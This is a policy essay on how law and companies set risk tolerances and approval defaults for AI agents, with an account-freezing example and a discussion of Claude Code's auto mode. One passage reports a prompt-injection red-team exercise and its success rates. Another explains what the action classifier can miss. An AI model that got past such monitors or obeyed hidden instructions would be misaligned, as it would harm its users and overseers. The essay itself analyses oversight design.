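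A regulator that already has the necessary powers can act faster than both courts and lawmakers. In early 2022 the US road-safety agency got Tesla to disable rolling stops within weeks of their first meeting, before anyone had reported an injury. A court usually could not have acted until someone had been hurt.

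## Setting the default and deciding who may change it

The prospect of paying damages gives a deployer some reason to be cautious, but the deployer still chooses the agent's risk tolerance. A lawmaker who finds that too weak can limit the deployer's freedom to choose, anywhere from slightly to completely. A company's board has the same range of options when it decides how much say to give its own fraud team.

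### Five rules, from loosest to strictest

If deployers are free to choose, they can pick any setting and pay whatever a court later awards. This is fine when the deployer bears nearly all the harm, or when the people affected can bargain with the deployer. For example, someone whose shopping agent can waste only her own money doesn't need a regulator to set its limits.

A disclosure rule doesn't restrict the choice of risk tolerance, but it requires the deployer to publish the setting or its effects. It costs little, and the regulator doesn't have to know which setting is best. But it helps only people who can act on what they learn, which a pedestrian usually can't.

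A default applies until someone changes it, and the altering rule sets who may change it and on what conditions. This arrangement suits cases where one setting is right for most deployers but a few have good reasons to differ. A payment company that serves only large businesses might justify a different threshold from one that holds people's wages. The conditions can range from a click to a regulator's written permission, so two laws with the same default can differ greatly in strictness.

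A permitted range rules out the extremes and allows any setting between them, like the approved glucose targets on an insulin pump. The regulator only has to identify the clearly bad settings. Deployers that profit from aggressive settings will tend to choose ones near the aggressive limit, so most of the protection depends on where the regulator sets that limit.

A regulator can fix one risk setting that no one else may change. Inspectors can check it easily, and no company can gain by letting its agents take more risks than its rivals' agents do. This works best when having everyone follow the same rule matters more than which rule it is, as with the side of the road people drive on, but it works badly if deployers' circumstances differ or the regulator has misjudged the consequences.

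Lawmakers can also combine these rules, for instance by permitting a range, putting a default inside it and making companies publish their results.

### The five rules applied to account freezes

Suppose the payment company has three groups of 1,000 suspicious accounts, each with a different true probability of fraud, not the agent's inflated estimate. As before, a missed fraud costs the company $400, and a wrongful freeze costs the company $10 and the customer $90.

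| Chance of fraud in the group | Company's gain from freezing the group | Gain to company and customers together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10,500 | −$75,000 |
| 15% | $51,500 | −$25,000 |
| 25% | $92,500 | $25,000 |

The company gains from freezing every group, but only the last freeze is worthwhile overall. The five rules lead to these results, with the default shown under two different altering rules:

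| Rule | Groups the company freezes | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | All three | −$75,000 |
| Disclosure of wrongful freezes | All three, unless enough customers leave | −$75,000 or better |
| Default of 20%, which the company may change at will | All three | −$75,000 |
| Default of 20%, which the company may lower only if it compensates every wronged customer in full | 25% only | $25,000 |
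| Permitted range starting at 10% | 15% and 25% | $0 |
| Fixed threshold of 20% | 25% only | $25,000 |

Disclosure would work only if it drove away many customers. Freezing the two lower groups earns the company $62,000. If each customer brings in $50 of profit a year, about 1,240 would have to leave to cancel that gain. The company also shouldn't publish its exact threshold, because fraudsters would stay just below it. The number and length of wrongful freezes would be more useful to customers and less useful to fraudsters.

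The fixed threshold does well here because the regulator happened to choose the right number. If a wrongful freeze really cost the customer $200, the best threshold would be 34%, and a fixed 20% would require the company to freeze the 25% group at a combined loss of $57,500.

A range is less sensitive to such errors. The earlier estimates of the best threshold ran from 11% to 34%, depending on the customer's loss and on whether anyone repays the victim, so a regulator could allow any threshold from 10% to 35%. The upper limit protects people like the pensioner from a company that doesn't have to repay fraud victims and so has little reason to freeze anyone.

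These limits must refer to the true chance of fraud, because an 80% score from the agent in the earlier test meant very little. An auditor could test a 10% minimum by checking whether at least a tenth of the accounts that only just passed the threshold were fraudulent.

### Why people keep a default

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large US company that began automatically enrolling new workers in its pension plan in 1998. Workers could opt out or change the terms at any time. Of those hired under the new system, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before.

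The default put 3% of a worker's pay into a money market fund, a very cautious investment. About 60% of the new participants kept both the rate and the fund, though hardly any earlier worker had chosen that combination. Some had probably never got round to changing it, and others seem to have taken the default as advice from their employer. So the policy got many more people saving, but it also left some of them saving less, and more cautiously, than they would have if choosing for themselves. US pension rules no longer treat such a fund as a suitable long-term default.

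These workers were deciding about their own money, and their employer had little reason to talk them out of the default. Neither is true of a payment company that reviews its fraud losses every month and employs people to reduce them. Inertia is more likely to affect a small shop that installs a fraud filter and never opens the settings page, so the developer's default may matter most for the smallest deployers.

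### Defaults that draw out information

Sometimes a lawmaker wants people to change the default. The law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner explained why in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). If one party to a contract knows something the other doesn't, the law can set a default that the better-informed party dislikes. To escape it, that party has to reveal what it knows. Ayres and Gertner called this a penalty default.

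Their main example is Hadley v. Baxendale (1854). A mill's crankshaft broke, a carrier was late delivering it for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The English court refused to award the owners their lost profits, because the carrier had had no reason to expect such a large loss. Under that default, a customer with unusually urgent goods has to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

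A 20% default could work the same way on the payment company, which knows far more about its fraud than anyone else. If it wanted 5%, it would have to explain why. But the carrier in Hadley was a party to the contract and could use what it learned. The pensioner has no contract with the payment company, and most account holders wouldn't read the explanation or be able to check it. So the explanation has to go to someone who can judge it on their behalf.

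### Defaults that banks talked customers out of

Since 2010, US banks have needed a customer's consent before charging a fee for covering a cash withdrawal or one-off debit card purchase that overdraws the account. The default is no coverage and no fee. Banks had been earning billions of dollars a year from overdraft fees, so they lost money whenever a customer kept the default.

*When Nudges Fail* (2013), by the law professor Lauren Willis, describes how banks got round the default. They warned customers that they were about to lose their overdraft "protection", asked them repeatedly in branches, by post, by phone and online, and made agreeing easier than refusing. Customers who overdrew often, and so had the most to lose from the fees, were especially likely to agree. In a 2011 survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, about 60% of those who had opted in said an important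 reason was to avoid a fee for having their card declined, though banks don't generally charge one.

In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued TCF National Bank, alleging that it had obscured its overdraft fees and rewarded staff for getting customers to opt in. About two-thirds of TCF's customers had opted in, more than three times the rate the bureau gave for other banks. TCF settled in 2018 and agreed to pay customers back $25 million.

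Willis concludes that defaults tend to fail when a firm has a strong reason to oppose them and can control how customers opt out. Many developers of agents are in this position. A developer that earns more when its agent does more can put a "don't ask again" button on every approval request, and the user will see that button many times a day.

### What the altering rule has to do for outsiders

TCF had to persuade its customers, but a payment company would have nobody to persuade if the law set a 20% default and let the company choose another number. The default restrains only the company, which gains by abandoning it. It therefore does nothing for the people it is supposed to protect unless the altering rule requires more than the company's own decision.

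Paperwork alone won't stop the company from changing the default. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 2.4% earns it $62,000 on the accounts in the example, so it would still make the change if the forms cost $5,000. If it also had to pay $90 to each of the 1,800 innocent customers whose accounts it would then freeze, those payments would total $162,000 and the company would keep the default.

In *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012), which sets out an economic theory of altering rules, Ayres argues that lawmakers can make a default deliberately hard to change when a change would harm outsiders. The result lies somewhere between an ordinary default and a ban. For the payment company, the conditions might be:

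- The fraud team may propose a new threshold, but someone whose pay doesn't depend on fraud losses must approve it.
- The proposal must include test results at the old and new thresholds, covering both wrongful freezes and missed fraud.
- A regulator receives the results 30 days before the change and can block it.
- The permission lapses after a year, or sooner if the model under the agent changes.
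- During a sudden wave of fraud, the company may change the threshold at once, but only for three days.

The conditions have to apply to raising the threshold as well as lowering it, since either change puts somebody at greater risk.

Expiry matters because people forget what they have permitted. Companies told the DRCF (2026) that an agent's authority can become unclear as it keeps working after the first instruction. One remedy they mentioned was to tie permission to the task, so that an agent looking for a mortgage loses its authority once the user has one.

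### How users loosen approval rules

The most detailed figures on what users do with an agent's settings come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Until August 2026, its default was to ask the user before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative" and says that some developers turned off all the checks.

Users loosened the approval rule as they gained experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, notes on the same Anthropic data, the share passed 40% among people who had used the tool at least 750 times. These users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for beginners. They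 seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to watching for trouble.

It isn't clear how much of this reflects growing trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's account, notes that the default required approval for every action, so some users may just have been changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who found the agent unreliable may also have quit before their 750th session, which would leave a bolder group even if nobody's trust had grown.

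Experience is a reasonable guide when the user suffers from the mistakes. A programmer who loses an afternoon's work because the agent ran a bad command will probably tighten the rule. If the command damages someone else's system, she may never hear about it and may think the agent has made no mistakes.

Keeping the approvals doesn't guarantee much care either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of requests and that many stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. A randomized trial in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) is more worrying. Fifty professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an agent that favoured a randomly chosen option at certain points, and they went with the agent's option 86% of the time.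 Because that option was chosen at random, the agent's advice contained no information about which option was better.

### When the developer changes the default

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped making user approval of every action the default in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published a week before the change, announced that new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans would run in "auto mode". In this mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous or don't match what the user asked for.

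Anthropic mainly argued that the old default protected people badly. In its tests, human reviewers caught 13.6% of disguised dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. In real use, 6.3% of manually approved sessions led to serious unintended harm, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. If users chose the mode themselves, the two sets of sessions may have differed in other ways, so the second comparison is weaker than the first.

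Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack several agents with hidden instructions. None of the 720 attempts against the three Claude models running in auto mode succeeded, but these were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. A cautious auditor would count only the 72 scenarios, in which case the true success rate of the attacks could still be about 4%.

Under the altering rule that came with the change, a user can leave auto mode with a keystroke, and a company's administrator can fix the mode for all staff or turn auto mode off. At one customer, Garner Health, an administrator made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Users who had already set their own default kept it, and large business customers had to opt in at first. The classifier always blocks certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site, so a user who wants to take them must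 leave auto mode or run the command personally.

As a default for users, this is well designed, and Anthropic published more evidence for it than most developers do, but it does less for outsiders. The classifier mainly checks whether an action fits the user's intentions, so it will catch an agent that misunderstands an instruction but may not catch an agent that faithfully carries out an aggressive one. Anthropic also profits when its agents work longer without stopping, and it decided alone, with a week's notice, to change the behavior of a great many agents. That is tolerable for a tool that mostly edits its user's own code, but a developer that made the same kind of change to agents that freeze accounts or send money would change the risk for people who had never heard of it.

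### Proposals for agents

OpenAI made an early attempt at general rules in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published in December 2023. Yonadav Shavit and his co-authors recommended that developers give agents sensible defaults, such as disrupting as little as possible and asking when the user's wishes are unclear, and that humans approve the most consequential actions. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that the paper doesn't explicitly discuss what attitude to risk an agent should have.

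Clatterbuck and colleagues took up that question with a grant from OpenAI. For agents that are tools rather than personal representatives, they suggest a menu of ready-made risk profiles with track records that users can compare, much as investors compare funds. That would be much better than a label such as "Balanced". But unlike a fund's track record, which shows what happened to its investors, an agent's would also have to show what happened to everyone else. Otherwise, a profile called "Maximize revenue" might look excellent because its record left out the honest buyers it turned away.

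MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents the framework as guidance that the government will keep revising. The framework focuses more on checkpoints than on profiles. IMDA advises companies to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit the approvals regularly because people come to trust a system that usually works. The payment company could audit its approvals by mixing accounts it knows to be innocent into the freezes its staff review, and counting how many of those freezes the staff reject.

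Cybersecurity agencies in the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) summarises it as telling organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks, require human approval for high-risk actions, and put reversibility ahead of efficiency until security standards mature. The guidance also suggests asking whether the task needs an agent at all. It mainly addresses the security of the organisation that runs the agent, so it offers little to people outside the organisation who are harmed by a secure agent.

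In the UK, the DRCF regulators' foresight paper of March 2026 calls for clear thresholds at which an agent must seek human approval, but states that it isn't regulatory policy. On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms launching personal agents (DRCF, 2026). KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), which draws on two published summaries, reports that firms must meet their legal duties before launch, assess the risks and leave users in control. The letter reportedly creates no new rule.

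Eight days later, when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK, the CMA (2026) gave more detail. It said suppliers must make it easy for consumers to control how much the agent does without asking, and make sure they understand what each choice will change. It also encouraged customers to set approvals according to the risks they will accept, and reminded them that they can start with the most limited mode. This is good advice for someone whose own money is at stake. But an agent that sends messages, disputes bills or posts reviews also affects other people, and we can't infer their willingness to accept risk from the customer's.

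| Document | What it recommends on settings | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 paper | Unobtrusive default behaviour, approval for consequential actions | None |
| Clatterbuck and colleagues | A menu of risk profiles with track records | None |
| Singapore's framework | Approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, with audits | Guidance |
| Allied cyber agencies' advice | Low-risk tasks first, approval for high-risk actions | Guidance |
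| UK regulators' letter | Safeguards before launch, users in control | No new rule, but existing law binds |
| CMA statement on Muse | Easy control over the agent's autonomy | An interpretation of binding consumer law |

None of these documents gives a numerical risk tolerance. In mid-2026, UK regulators were still asking, in the DRCF's *Call for Input*, how far consumers should have to understand and manage the risks of AI. According to Wiggin, they also asked whether any risks to consumers are "tolerable" and how to define them.

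### What the law in force requires

No law in force in the EU, the UK or the US appears to set a default risk tolerance for general-purpose agents, the kind that can answer email, book a trip and buy shoes. Some laws require human oversight and others set particular defaults, but none specifies how likely or serious a harm must be before such an agent has to stop and ask.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to design them so that a person can understand, override and stop them. Deployers must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not set a level of caution, requiring only that oversight match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. It prescribes a particular approval rule only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two qualified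 people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU has moved to postpone most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems would largely not apply to the account-freezing agent, because the Act counts software that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts software that detects financial fraud. EU data protection law may be more useful to the customer, since it often gives people a right to human review when a machine alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. That right helps her after a freeze but doesn't limit how many accounts the company may freeze.

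EU law sets defaults in other areas. Data protection law requires companies' products to process, by default, only the personal data needed for each purpose. Consumer law bans sellers from using pre-ticked boxes to add extra charges, and customers who have paid such charges can get their money back. The consumer rule combines a default, an altering rule and a remedy, and it has worked without a regulator deciding which extras people ought to buy. A lawmaker could copy it for agents, for example by requiring developers to refund any purchase above a set amount if the user had not expressly allowed it.

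The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law aimed at manipulative design in websites and apps. It could limit the tricks developers use to get users to loosen a setting, but it won't bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it and it takes effect. Because consumer law protects the person using the agent, even a strong version might do little for the people the agent acts on.

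### The case against mandates

Opponents of mandatory settings argue that regulators will demand too much caution, because the public blames them for accidents and rarely for lost benefits. Claude Code's old default shows how this could go wrong. In early 2026, a legislator could easily have required programming agents to ask before every action. By Anthropic's figures, such a law would have locked in a safeguard that missed more than 86% of disguised dangerous commands. Constant requests were also pushing engineers at Gusto, a payroll company, towards skipping the checks entirely, so the company adopted auto mode.

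This is a strong argument against requiring a particular method, but a regulator could require a result instead. A rule that an agent's safeguards must catch 80% of dangerous commands in a standard test would have allowed auto mode and ruled out approvals that nobody reads. Rules can also penalise over-caution, as the 35% upper limit on the freezing threshold does when a company is too slow to act. A regulator can make companies report their agents' failures to act as well as their mistaken actions.

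Opponents also point out that regulators know less than companies do. The payment company sees every transaction, while the regulator sees a quarterly report. This is a reason for regulators not to set an exact threshold, but setting a minimum requires much less knowledge. If the suspicious accounts are spread evenly over the probabilities between the company's 2.4% threshold and the ideal 20%, a minimum of 10% would still prevent about two-thirds of the net loss, because freezes based on the weakest evidence do the most harm. The company's greater knowledge also doesn't help its customers if it earns more by using the wrong threshold.

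The hardest objection to answer is that rules go out of date quickly. Firms told the DRCF that agents act and change much faster than any review process can follow. A threshold that is right for this year's model may be wrong after an update. Expiry dates help, as do rules about results, which still apply when the technology changes. But results take time to measure. If a disaster occurs once in a million decisions, a regulator who waits for the figures will learn of it only after people have been hurt. A crude cap, such as a maximum payment or a maximum number of freezes per hour, is better for those cases even if it is somewhat out of date.

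The same firms asked the DRCF to scale their duties to an agent's autonomy and the setting it works in. Setting is a sensible criterion, but autonomy is a poor one, since even a simple filter with almost no autonomy can freeze thousands of accounts. It would make more sense to scale the duties to how much an agent can take from people who didn't choose the agent.

Mandates can also favour big companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. A default with a demanding altering rule burdens small companies less than it appears to, because a start-up that keeps the 20% threshold has nothing to file. Only a company that wants to depart from the threshold has to pay for the tests.
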